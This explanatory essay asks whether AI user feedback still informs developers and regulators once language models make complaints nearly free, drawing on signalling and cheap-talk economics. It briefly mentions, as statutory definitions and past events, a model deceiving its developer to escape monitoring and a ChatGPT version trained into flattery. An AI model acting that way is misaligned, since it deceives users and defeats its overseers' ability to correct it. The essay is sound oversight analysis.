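# Does user feedback still inform AI oversight when complaints cost almost nothing to produce?

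## What can overseers learn from user feedback on AI?

User feedback on AI is what people tell a developer or a public authority about how an AI system behaved when they used it. It ranges from a thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply to a signed complaint to a regulator. Developers test their systems before release, but no test covers everything users will later ask for, so developers and regulators (together, "overseers") depend partly on users to learn how a system behaves in practice. A feedback channel is any way for a user to reach an overseer.

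Writing a complaint used to take some time and skill. A language model can now write a fluent, detailed one in seconds, and a simple program can send thousands. An overseer who once took a hundred long letters as a sign of trouble may no longer be able to do so. How much that matters depends on what information accompanies a complaint and what the overseer wants to find out.

### Where users report, and who reads it

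The most common feedback channel is the pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 mostly popular products with generative AI features and found no feedback mechanism in 8 of them. In the others, feedback usually started with a two-way vote, often followed by a list of preset problems or a text box. A rating is a vote or score with little or no text. A report is a message that describes a particular fault or harm, and a flag is a one-click report.

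A user who rates a response usually gives the company much more than the vote. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation behind a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's policy, in *Is my data used for model training?*, is to store the whole conversation for up to five years and remove the link to the user's ID before using it. Google states in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that specially trained teams review feedback on its Gemini chatbot. If a user has turned off activity saving, sending feedback still gives Google up to the last 24 hours of chats.

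Satisfaction surveys can provide far less information than other kinds of feedback. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, prompts users to rate how the session is going and records only the rating unless they agree to a separate request for the transcript, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. The agent's feedback command sends the full conversation, including code, and can also open a public issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track bugs.

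When complaints take almost no effort to write, the attached conversation matters a great deal because it lets a developer check the complaint against what the model said. Someone can invent a description of a bad reply, but cannot easily invent a reply that is stored on the developer's own servers. They can still coax the model into a bad answer and then report it. Removing user IDs protects privacy, though it may also make it harder for an analyst to see that fifty complaints came from one account. These policies cover what the companies collect, but not how much of it anyone reads. Some of the users whom Frik and colleagues interviewed doubted that product teams would read their comments.

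ChatGPT users can report a serious problem by tapping the thumbs-down, selecting an issue and choosing "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's instructions for reporting content. A web form also takes reports on shared links, custom chatbots and forum posts, and the company's Model Quality team may review the reports. Elsewhere, such options are hard to find or absent. Frik and colleagues found that preset lists of issues always included problems such as relevance and accuracy, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. They also asked 13 eBay users to report imagined problems through a prototype. Some of those given serious problems ignored the thumbs buttons and looked for a reporting link or customer support. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that developers who monitor only thumbs ratings will miss some of the most important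 complaints.

Users also complain publicly on social media, in forums and on issue trackers, which are open lists of software faults. Anyone, including journalists, can read these posts. The writer chooses what evidence to attach, and it is often no more than a screenshot.

Incident databases are a step further removed from users. They are public collections of cases in which an AI system did harm or nearly did, and researchers, policymakers and product developers consult them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the size of the two best known: 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD monitor also lists 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly lead to an incident. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists several more databases that take reports about any company's systems, including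 MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI.

The AI Incident Database invites anyone to submit a case "when in doubt", but its *Editorial and Research Guide* requires a specific event, a harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI, and a source that describes it. A private complaint therefore seldom gets in until somebody has published it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, shows that this filter can remove the accounts of the people affected. Every account in the study came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came from a child.

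### Official routes in California and the European Union

California and the EU have both created ways for the public to report AI systems to an authority, but these are narrower than they first appear.

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It requires developers of "frontier" models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to publish a way for people to contact them. It also requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to let developers and the public report a "critical safety incident". A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal, where developers and the public can file confidentially.

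Few ordinary complaints would qualify. The California Legislature confined the term to four things:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
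- a model's deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A user whose chatbot defamed him or deleted his files has no incident that qualifies for a report. The office "shall" review reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. That summary will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, so it may omit public reports that the office never reads.

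The EU's route covers more kinds of wrong. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products on sale obey EU rules, even if the complainant has not been harmed. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* reproduces the wording, under which the authority must take complaints "into account" and handle them under its own procedures but does not have to investigate each one. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026, but Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows that the consolidated text still includes the right to complain.

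Where a complaint goes depends on the AI system. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the European Commission's AI Office itself handles complaints about systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, except for some sensitive uses, and about systems inside very large platforms and search engines such as YouTube or Google Search. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page requires complainants to give their names and contact details, the country of the incident and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. They get a reference number, and the office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. According to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the tool is open to consumers and public interest groups as well as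 people directly affected.

The tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, such as assessing systemic risks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel for complaints about those breaches, open only to firms that build products on such a model. People who work with or for a provider can report anonymously through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An ordinary user who suspects that a model's maker skipped its risk assessment belongs to neither group.

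All other AI systems fall to national authorities, and not every country had one ready. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that 9 of the 27 member states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, 12 had partly done so and 6 had designated none. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, gave a fuller list in September, with 41 market surveillance authorities across 30 European countries. Some of the difference may come from appointments over the summer, and some from a looser test, since he lists central bodies for Austria and Belgium, where the institute had found only bodies that were expected to be designated. A complainant in a country without a confirmed authority may still have to ask whom to write to.

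### Noticing, measuring and steering

Overseers put feedback to three uses, and each needs a different kind of information.

To notice a problem, an overseer needs only one report that is specific enough to check. If a user reports that the AI described a lethal dose as safe, and the conversation confirms it, the developer has learned of the fault from a single message. Overseers miss the problem when they can't find that message among the others, or can't do the work of checking whether it is true.

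The number of reports equals the number of people affected by a fault multiplied by the share of them who report it, plus the background complaints that arrive when nothing new has gone wrong. If a fault affects 10,000 people and 1% report it, they produce 100 reports. If drafting help raises that share to 3%, they produce 300 reports of the same amount of harm. Overseers can therefore use counts to measure how common a fault is only if the reporting share and the background stay roughly constant, or if someone tracks how they change.

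Incident databases are good evidence that a kind of failure occurs, but even without machine-written complaints they are poor evidence of how often it does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which attempts to build an AI incident index for insurers, warns that counts rise when AI draws public attention and may fall as AI becomes routine and individual cases become less newsworthy. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that reliance on the media over-represents large, English-speaking companies. Slow harms such as growing emotional dependence seldom produce a single reportable event, so *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* treats them as under-counted. Atherton (2026), reporting on the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, explains that some clusters came from editors working through older coverage. According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), an entry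 can take anywhere from days to months to appear.

Training a model on user feedback requires many judgements about which replies are better, from people who tend to approve of what the developer wants. Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large sample, but a preference that many users share remains, and training on ratings can build it into the model, as happened with flattery in a 2025 version of ChatGPT.

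### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a report is. It is the probability of receiving the report if the fault exists, divided by the probability of receiving it if the fault does not exist. A report with a ratio of 1 is no evidence of whether the fault exists, because it was equally likely either way.

Suppose a developer has updated a chatbot and thinks there is a 10% chance that the update made it give wrong drug doses. If it did, the chance of at least one complaint about doses in the first week is 60%. If it did not, the chance is 5%, since some users misread correct answers. A complaint that week is therefore 12 times as likely if the update caused the fault (0.60 / 0.05). If one arrives, the odds of a fault rise from 1:9 to 12:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 57%.

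Now suppose there is also an independent 50% chance each week, whether or not there is a fault, that somebody sends a fabricated complaint about doses, meaning one with no real grievance behind it. The chance of at least one complaint becomes 80% with a fault and 52.5% without one. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and receiving a complaint in a given week raises the probability of a fault only to about 14%. Honest users still write, but their complaints are hard to tell from the fabricated ones.

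The ratio depends on everything that reaches the reader with the complaint, not just its text. A complaint that comes with the stored conversation can keep a high ratio however its text was written, because the developer can check the dose. A regulator who gets only a description and a screenshot has less evidence, and may have to ask the company for the rest of the conversation.

### How much of the complaint is the machine's?

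"AI-generated complaint" lumps together practices that have little in common. An AI system can:

- polish the text, as when a user writes the complaint and asks for better grammar;
- draft it from a few words about what happened;
- assemble evidence from logs, screenshots or past conversations;
- file it unprompted for a real user, as an agent might after failing to obtain a refund for its owner;
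- invent it for nobody, describing an event that never happened.

An AI-written complaint is not necessarily fabricated, because a real user may have had the problem it describes. That user may also be lying, but people fabricated complaints by hand long before they had software to help. An overseer who discards everything that reads like AI will therefore throw out true reports.

Help from AI can make a user's report more useful. *FeedAIde* (Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej, 2026) describes a tool that gathers evidence and helps draft the report. When a user shakes the phone, the tool captures a screenshot, device details and a log of recent actions. A language model then offers up to three guesses at what the user wants to report, asks two follow-up questions and writes a summary for the developers. The researchers tested the tool on a gym's staff app, whose roughly 20 active users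 had submitted only two reports in more than a year. Participants recreated four earlier bug reports and feature requests, using both the tool and the app's plain text form. Two industry experts assessed the 54 resulting reports and judged those from the tool better, especially in completeness.

Because the researchers supplied the cases, the experiment measured how well people describe a known problem. It could not measure whether easier reporting brings in more false reports. A user who picks from a model's three guesses may also report the guess instead of the problem they had.

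Each kind of help affects the likelihood ratio differently. Polishing should barely change it, because the user has already decided to complain and written down why. Drafting makes users more likely to report real faults, but also passing irritations. Evidence from logs can raise the ratio if the reader can trust the logs. Unprompted filing removes the user's judgement that the matter was worth a complaint, though it may report a real loss that the user never noticed. Complaints invented without regard to the facts are equally common whether or not the fault exists, so they can only push the ratio towards 1.

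## What does the effort of complaining tell the reader?

If a complaint took an hour to write, a reader can infer that the writer thought the matter was worth an hour, even if the writer never says so. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have worked out when this kind of inference is sound. Their models concern job applicants, welfare claimants and demonstrators, and apply to AI feedback channels only where their assumptions hold there too.

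### When a cost separates people

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could learn something from a diploma even if education taught nothing useful. Before hiring, the employer can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's example, some applicants would produce 1 unit and others 2, and the employer pays people what it expects them to produce. An amount *y* of education costs *y* to a less productive applicant and only *y*/2 to a more productive one.

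Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** of education produces 2 and anyone with less produces 1. Less productive applicants skip education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be above 1. More productive applicants acquire it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, the employer's belief is therefore correct, and education reveals productivity.

This depends on what Spence calls the critical assumption, that the signal costs less for people who have the quality the employer is looking for. He counts time and mental strain as costs along with money. If education costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing. A useless requirement can persist, because any applicant who stopped meeting it would earn less.

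Detail in a complaint used to meet Spence's condition fairly well. A person who had lived through an episode could describe it from memory, while a fabricator had to invent particulars and keep them consistent. A language model produces invented particulars as cheaply as real ones, so plausible detail that nobody can check becomes weak evidence. Honest users may still have to supply it, since a complaint without it would now look careless. (Help with writing can also sharpen a signal, if it removes differences in fluency that had nothing to do with the grievance.)

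Spending nine minutes on a web form burdens an honest user about as much as a dishonest one, so Spence's condition fails. The effort can still separate people if some have more to gain than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, studied how a government can direct aid to needy people it cannot reliably identify. One of their tools is the "ordeal", an otherwise useless effort that applicants must make to qualify. Say one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10. If the effort of applying lowers wellbeing by 11 units, only the first person applies, and the government has sorted them without investigating either. Eyal and Herlitz give waiting times, travel and form-filling as examples from health care.

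In *When trusted signals collapse*, Stafford borrows a rule from evolutionary theory that a signal stays reliable only if it costs fakers more than the honest. The ordeal example suggests that this rule is stricter than necessary, because both people in it face the same cost of 11. But the example works only because the undeserving applicant has little to gain.

Ordeals also hurt the people they are meant to help. Nichols and Zeckhauser expect them to separate the needy from others best when they burden the needy least. Their example is a rule that pays for treatment only in hospital, where most very sick patients would rather be. Even that rule was a burden for a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, and President Reagan had it waived for her.

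Complaining is an ordeal in this sense. If a complaint takes nine minutes, the overseer can infer that the sender expected something worth at least that much time, such as redress, relief or a better product, but can't tell from the effort what it was.

### A million users and one fault

An invented example shows what happens when complaining takes less effort. Each month, 50,000 of a chatbot's million users have a minor grievance worth 0 to 10 minutes of effort to them, with every value equally likely. An update then introduces a fault that gives 2,000 other users a grievance worth 0 to 60 minutes. Users complain when their grievance is worth more effort to them than complaining takes.

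If complaining takes 9 minutes, only a tenth of the users with minor grievances complain, producing 5,000 background complaints. Of the 2,000 users who encountered the fault, 85% complain, or 1,700. Now suppose a language model drafts the text and complaining takes half a minute.

| | Complaining takes 9 minutes | Complaining takes half a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Background complaints | 5,000 | 47,500 |
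| Complaints about the fault | 1,700 | 1,983 |
| Share about the fault | 25% | 4% |
| Rise due to the fault, if the background varies only by chance | 24 standard deviations | 9 standard deviations |
| Rise due to the fault, if the background swings by 10% | 3.4 standard deviations | 0.4 standard deviations |

Cutting the time it takes to complain from 9 minutes to half a minute brings in 283 more reports of the fault and 42,500 more complaints about everything else. It also leaves the overseer with almost no way to tell how much someone minded from the fact that they complained. When complaining takes 9 minutes, only people willing to spend at least that long complain, and on average they would be willing to spend about 16. When it takes half a minute, that average falls to about 6.

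Whether the count is still useful depends on how steady the background is. The standard deviation measures how far a number typically is from its average. If users decide independently of one another, the standard deviation of the background is roughly the square root of its size, or about 71 complaints when the average is 5,000 and 218 when it is 47,500. The fault then stands out against either background, because chance would practically never produce a rise of nine standard deviations, let alone 24.

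Users do not decide independently, though. A news story, a price rise or a new position for the feedback button can influence thousands of them at once. Suppose such events give background complaints a standard deviation of 10% of their average, or 500 complaints when complaining takes more effort and 4,750 when it takes less. In the lower-effort case, the fault's 1,983 complaints are less than half a standard deviation.

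Suppose the developer investigates whenever the monthly count is two standard deviations above normal. Without a fault, and assuming bell-shaped variation, this triggers an investigation about 2% of the time, however long complaining takes. With the fault, it does so 92% of the time when complaining takes 9 minutes and 6% of the time when it takes half a minute. The likelihood ratio of a count that high therefore falls from about 40 to about 2.5.

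The 10% is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. Using the same percentage at both levels of effort is also an assumption, since the background might become proportionally steadier when more people contribute to it. A developer with a few years of complaint records could check both assumptions.

When complaining becomes easier, overseers who read complaints lose less information than those who only count them. Picking at random, they would need to read about 4 complaints on average to find one about the fault at the higher level of effort, and about 25 at the lower. They could easily read either number in a morning. If the fault affected 20 people instead of 2,000, they would need to read about 300 and 2,400 respectively, too many to read easily in a morning.

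Sorting by subject helps even more. Suppose the fault makes the chatbot give wrong drug doses, and 1% of the background complaints are about doses. The fault then adds 1,983 complaints to a background of 475, and swings of 10% in that background could not hide them. So when complaints become easier to submit, the total count loses much more reliability than the count for a specific problem that users can describe, as long as the senders are honest.

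Requiring more effort helps only up to a point. If complaining took 10 minutes, the minor complaints in this example would disappear entirely, and 1,667 of the people affected by the fault would still write. Each additional minute would deter another 33 of them without screening out any more minor complaints. Spence found the same in his job market model, where raising the requirement beyond what separates the two groups improves the sorting "not one bit". Real grievances have no such clear upper limit, so an overseer could not expect to calculate the ideal amount of effort.

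### One person with ten thousand messages

One person might also send 10,000 fabricated complaints to convince the developer that the chatbot gives wrong doses. At 9 minutes each, this would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. At half a minute each, it would take 83 hours, and a program could do it with almost no human effort.

The total rises to 59,483 complaints, of which 3% concern real experiences of the fault. Sorting by subject no longer helps the overseer, because the sender chose the subject, and the fabricated complaints about doses outnumber the real ones five to one. The same 10,000 messages could also arrive when there is no fault, and the overseer would see signs of a fault five times as large as the real one. An ordeal gives little protection against such a sender, who may be a competitor or a campaigner with much to gain.

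In Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), a political leader must choose a policy without knowing which is better. Citizens each have some private information and can take a public action that requires effort, such as joining a demonstration. Some extremists act regardless of what they know, to manipulate the leader, while others stay away, hoping to keep the leader uninformed. Many moderates are nearly indifferent between the policies and don't find acting worth the effort. That leaves "activist moderates", whose decision to act depends on their information. The leader estimates their number by subtracting the expected extremist turnout from the total, and changes policy if the estimate passes a threshold.

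An overseer can do the same kind of subtraction with users who complain about every update, given a decent estimate of how many complaints they will send. This is easier with demonstrations because each extremist adds only one person to the crowd. On a channel where one person can send 10,000 messages, extremists may send any number of complaints. Without an estimate of that number, the overseer cannot use the remaining complaints.

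Turnout also depends on what people expect others to do. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, Lohmann (1997) gives an example of ten people whose revolt succeeds if at least three join. Success is worth 1 to each person, and each has a private cost of joining between 0 and 1. People join if their cost is lower than the probability that their joining will decide the outcome. Three probabilities of each person joining are consistent with this rule: zero, about 3.6%, and about 28%. The same people with the same grievances may therefore revolt or stay silent. For an overseer, a quiet feedback channel is therefore poor evidence that users are content if those users think nobody reads what they write.

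Lohmann also contrasts action that takes effort or carries risk with survey answers, which carry no reward or penalty for accuracy and vary with the wording and order of the questions. Hundreds of thousands of people marched through Leipzig in November 1989 under a government that had put down an earlier revolt by force, so their protest was hard to dismiss on those grounds. A thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply is much closer to a survey answer.

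*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) models a protest in which a random number of activists turn up regardless of the facts. Each of the other citizens has some evidence about which policy is right. They differ in how burdensome they find taking part, and some enjoy it. Those who find it least burdensome always come and those who find it most burdensome never do, so only those in between decide by their evidence. The policymaker learns more from turnout when the difference between turnout when change is right and when it is wrong is large relative to the random variation in the number of activists.

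Suppose 20% of citizens decide whether to turn out based on their evidence. If change is right, 70% of them have evidence in its favour, and if it is wrong, 30% do. Turnout then differs between the two cases by 8% of the population. If the number of activists has a standard deviation of 2% of the population, that difference is four standard deviations, and the policymaker can rely on turnout. If the standard deviation is 20%, the policymaker can learn almost nothing from turnout.

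In this model, participation that takes no effort conveys nothing if the policymaker's preferences are far from the citizens' or if each citizen's evidence is weak. Requiring effort can then help by making participation credible. But if preferences are close enough and the evidence is good enough, effortless participation can convey everything the citizens know. How much an overseer loses when complaining becomes effortless therefore depends partly on how closely it already agrees with its users about what should count as a fault.

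Turnout can also stop being informative suddenly. As the activists become more unpredictable, the policymaker pays less attention to turnout. Citizens who expect to be ignored then stay at home, which makes turnout even less informative. Ekmekci and Lauermann find that beyond a certain level of noise, the only possible outcome is "babbling", in which participation conveys nothing and the policymaker disregards it. If AI feedback channels behave in the same way, someone who floods one with fabricated complaints could stop honest users from complaining just by making them believe that nobody is listening any more. Ekmekci and Lauermann do not test this on complaints, though they note that senators already worry about "bot-calling" when they judge opinion from calls to their offices.

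### When reacting to complaints makes them worse

The number of fabricated complaints depends in part on the overseer. If a developer gives compensation or priority to whichever group complains most, groups have a reason to complain more. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model this with people who differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can exaggerate. An observer sees only the action, which depends on both. As the stakes rise or exaggeration becomes easier, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

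A simple version appears in their companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). Applied to complaints, its main equation is

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

where *x* is the number of complaints that a group sends, *η* is the number it would send if nothing depended on the count, and *γ* is its gaming ability. The overseer chooses *β*, which is how strongly it responds to each extra complaint. The remaining term, *m*, is how easy exaggeration is for everybody, and this is what language models increase.

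Suppose that *η* and *γ* are unrelated and vary equally from group to group. If *m* is 1, an overseer that keeps adjusting its response to fit the latest data will settle at a *β* of 0.68, and 68% of the variation in complaint numbers will reflect real differences between groups. If *m* rises to 3, *β* settles at 0.40, and only 40% of the variation reflects real differences. The overseer responds less to complaints because it has noticed that they mean less, but this only partly offsets the effect of easier exaggeration.

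Frankel and Kartik's main result is that an overseer can do better by committing in advance to respond even less. In the example with *m* at 3, the best commitment is a *β* of one third. Groups then have less reason to exaggerate, and the share of the variation that is real rises to 50%. The commitment is hard to keep, because once the less exaggerated complaints arrive, the overseer would gain by responding to them more strongly. It would also be hard to defend if the complaints were about lethal advice. It suits decisions such as which feature to fix next, where an occasional wrong choice is tolerable.

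A signal can become more informative when people have a reason to exaggerate it. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) compared similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes assessment of their school or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap in scores between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, which suggests that wealthy students had prepared for it. Yet the entrance exam scores better predicted how students later did at university. One possible reason is that whatever helps a student prepare well for an exam also helps at university.

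Complaints would benefit in the same way only if the people best at exaggerating were also the people with the worst problems. This is plausible among honest users, since someone who has lost a year's work will go to more trouble to complain than someone who got a clumsy answer. But a person's skill at producing complaints with a script has nothing to do with whether they were harmed.

### What a free message can still convey

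Complaints that are free to send can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed "cheap talk", in which messages are free to send and nobody can verify them. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver chooses an action that affects both. They showed that the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist and supplied a correct one.

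Suppose the severity of a fault runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The developer wants to spend one hour on a complaint for each point of severity, while the user wants 10 hours more than that. If the developer believed every reported number, every user would add 10. If it then subtracted 10 from every report, users would add more, and the developer would soon be unable to infer severity from exact numbers.

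Users can still give the developer some information with two words, "minor" for a fault of severity below 30 and "serious" for one above. The developer responds with the average severity of each range, 15 hours for "minor" and 65 for "serious". A user with a fault of severity 20 wants 30 hours, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so they have no reason to exaggerate. A user at exactly 30 wants 40 hours, halfway between the two responses, which is why the boundary lies there. If users wanted only 2 extra hours, they could use up to five grades. If they wanted 25 or more extra hours, the developer could learn nothing from their messages.

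The developer mostly loses detail about the worst cases. "Serious" covers everything from 30 to 100, so an irritating fault and a dangerous one get the same label. The example also assumes that users would not want too much attention. A user who wants the largest possible refund will always choose the word that brings the largest response, so the developer learns nothing about the fault from it.

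In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) studied senders who can use both free messages and messages in which lying has a cost. As that cost shrinks, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk, where all messages are free. Requiring half a minute of effort to submit a complaint is therefore not much better than requiring none, at least against someone with a strong reason to lie.

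Messages that take almost no effort to write are most useful when they come from people who want what the overseer wants. A programmer who relies on a coding agent and wants its bugs fixed has little reason to mislead the company that makes it, while a user seeking compensation has more. The overseer may not be able to tell from the text which of them wrote a message if the same model drafted both. A sender's record may help. Spence limited his analysis to people who enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for honesty, but someone who has sent a developer twenty accurate reports has such a reputation and would lose it by sending a false one. An overseer can use this record only if it tracks who sent each report, which conflicts with removing user IDs from feedback.

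Evidence that the overseer can check can be credible even if it took the sender no effort and the two have different interests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The stored conversation behind a complaint comes close to verifiable disclosure, but an effortless complaint that reaches a regulator without that conversation is still cheap talk.

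If the overseer spends five minutes checking each complaint in the example, leaving out the fabricated ones, the checks take about 560 hours in total when a complaint takes 9 minutes to make and about 4,100 hours when it takes half a minute. Meanwhile, the total time users spend complaining falls from about 1,000 hours to 400.

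## Who complains, and who leaves without a word?

An overseer can infer that someone who put some effort into a complaint cared about the problem, but many other people may have had the same problem and said nothing. *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) cites an estimate that only 5% of consumers affected by fraud complain to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, an American non-profit that takes complaints about companies. The evidence suggests that these 5% have different problems from the other 95%, so multiplying their complaints by 20 would probably not give an overseer a fair picture of the harm.

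### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to declining quality. Customers can leave (exit) or try to change things (voice). Voice includes complaining to management, appealing to a higher authority and protesting publicly. A company that loses customers learns that something is wrong, but it needs voice to find out what the problem is.

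Customers with no alternative have more reason to spend time complaining than those who can easily switch, but less power to make the company respond, because they can't threaten to leave.

When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are likely to notice early and move their children. These parents would also have complained most effectively to the principal and the school board, so the school loses its best critics when it most needs them. Loyalty, by which Hirschman meant a reluctance to leave even when dissatisfied, keeps some of them there long enough to complain.

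The same could happen to an AI coding tool. Suppose an update makes it write insecure code for 10,000 users. Each month, 10% of the 1,000 experts notice and complain, but only 0.1% of the 9,000 beginners do, so the developer gets 109 complaints a month. If half the experts then switch to a rival, it gets 59. Complaints have fallen by 46%, although 95% of the users remain and the tool's code is just as insecure.

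Hirschman left open whether competition produces more complaints or fewer. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, built a model to settle this. A customer whose product gets worse can complain at a cost of *C*, counting time and trouble as money, and the company can respond with a concession worth *B*. A customer who complains and gets nothing leaves for good. Complaining is worthwhile only if *B* is at least *C*, and the company will offer *B* only if keeping the customer is worth at least that much. Both hold when

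*C* ≤ *B* ≤ *δ*(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*(1 − *s*))

where *p* − *c* is what the company earns from the customer in each period before any concessions, *s* is the chance of a fault in each period, and *δ* is how much both sides value the next period relative to the present one.

If *δ* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.1, a company that earns $2 a month from a customer would concede up to about $9.50, and one that earns 50 cents would concede up to about $2.40. If complaining takes $5 worth of effort, only the more profitable company's customers will bother. If a language model reduces that to 25 cents, both companies' customers will. The economic model assumes that the company can verify every fault, which rules out false complaints. It therefore shows how easier complaining could help honest customers, but does not cover the damage that fabricated complaints could do.

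Because companies with more market power usually earn more from each customer, the model predicts more complaints about them. A complete monopoly may be an exception, since its customers have nowhere else to go. Gans and colleagues tested this prediction on almost 4 million tweets to or about seven US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. For each city and day, they compared the number of tweets about an airline from users there with the airline's late and cancelled flights. They controlled for anything that affected the whole city that day, such as weather.

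When an airline's delays and cancellations were one standard deviation above normal, tweets were only 0.078 standard deviations above normal, so an overseer who saw only the tweets would have had trouble picking out the bad days. The effect was about 85% larger where the airline ran 30–50% of flights than where it ran less than 15%, and more than twice as large where it ran over half. Beard, Macher and Mayo likewise found fewer complaints about local telephone companies where there was more competition (*Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*). An overseer who ranks AI companies by number of complaints may therefore be measuring their market position as well as their faults.

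The airlines publicly answered 21% of the tweets. They were more likely to answer people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme or lived in a city where the airline was strong. People who got an answer were more likely to tweet again, so a company that replies mostly to its most profitable customers may discourage the others from writing again.

### The victims who stay silent

A neighbourhood that sends few complaints may have few problems, or its residents may seldom complain. To distinguish the two, *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) compares the areas where fraud victims lived with the areas that complaints came from. Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, located the victims using customer lists from nine companies that the authorities had pursued for fraud or similar practices.

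In the five cases where victims typically lost between $30 and $110, the authorities and the Better Business Bureau received between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. The rate was between 28 and 144 per 1,000 in the four cases where victims typically lost about $500 or more. This fits the theory of ordeals, since people who have lost more should be willing to put more effort into complaining. Even in the case with the highest rate, where victims lost about $2,800 each, at least 85% of them apparently did not complain.

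The largest case had 12.3 million victims and 4,271 complaints, and the smallest had 1,801 victims and 259 complaints. The largest drew about 16 times as many complaints as the smallest, but it had about 6,800 times as many victims and, by Raval's approximate figures, cost them 100 to 220 times as much money in total. When complaining takes effort, an overseer can easily miss a harm that is minor for each person but affects millions. A chatbot that gives slightly bad financial advice to everyone who asks could do this kind of harm.

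These rates could be too low or too high. The complaints database normally keeps records for only five years, so some complaints may be missing. But Raval included only companies with at least 150 complaints and a completed legal case, which excludes frauds that almost nobody reported.

After accounting for factors such as income and education, Raval found that complaints per victim fell by 61% as the share of Black residents in an area rose from 0 to 100%, and by 43% as the Hispanic share did. Ignorance of the procedure is probably not the main cause, because the gap also appeared in cases where victims lost thousands of dollars and had a strong reason to find out where to complain. Distrust of government is probably not the main cause either, since complaints to the Better Business Bureau, a private organization, showed a similar pattern. Raval thinks lower trust in society as a whole is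 a more likely cause, but his evidence for this comes largely from surveys and earlier research, and he did not question the victims themselves.

The gap is large enough to change an overseer's conclusions. In 2015, heavily Black areas sent only slightly more complaints per resident than areas with few Black residents. After adjusting for how often victims complain, Raval estimated that residents of heavily Black areas were victimised at more than three times the rate of residents in the other areas.

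Who complains also depends on the channel. Raval's *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which takes complaints about financial products, received them at much higher rates from Black and college-educated areas than the FTC or the Better Business Bureau did. By the same logic, users who press a chatbot's thumbs-down button may be quite different from those who write to a regulator.

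### What changes when complaining gets easier

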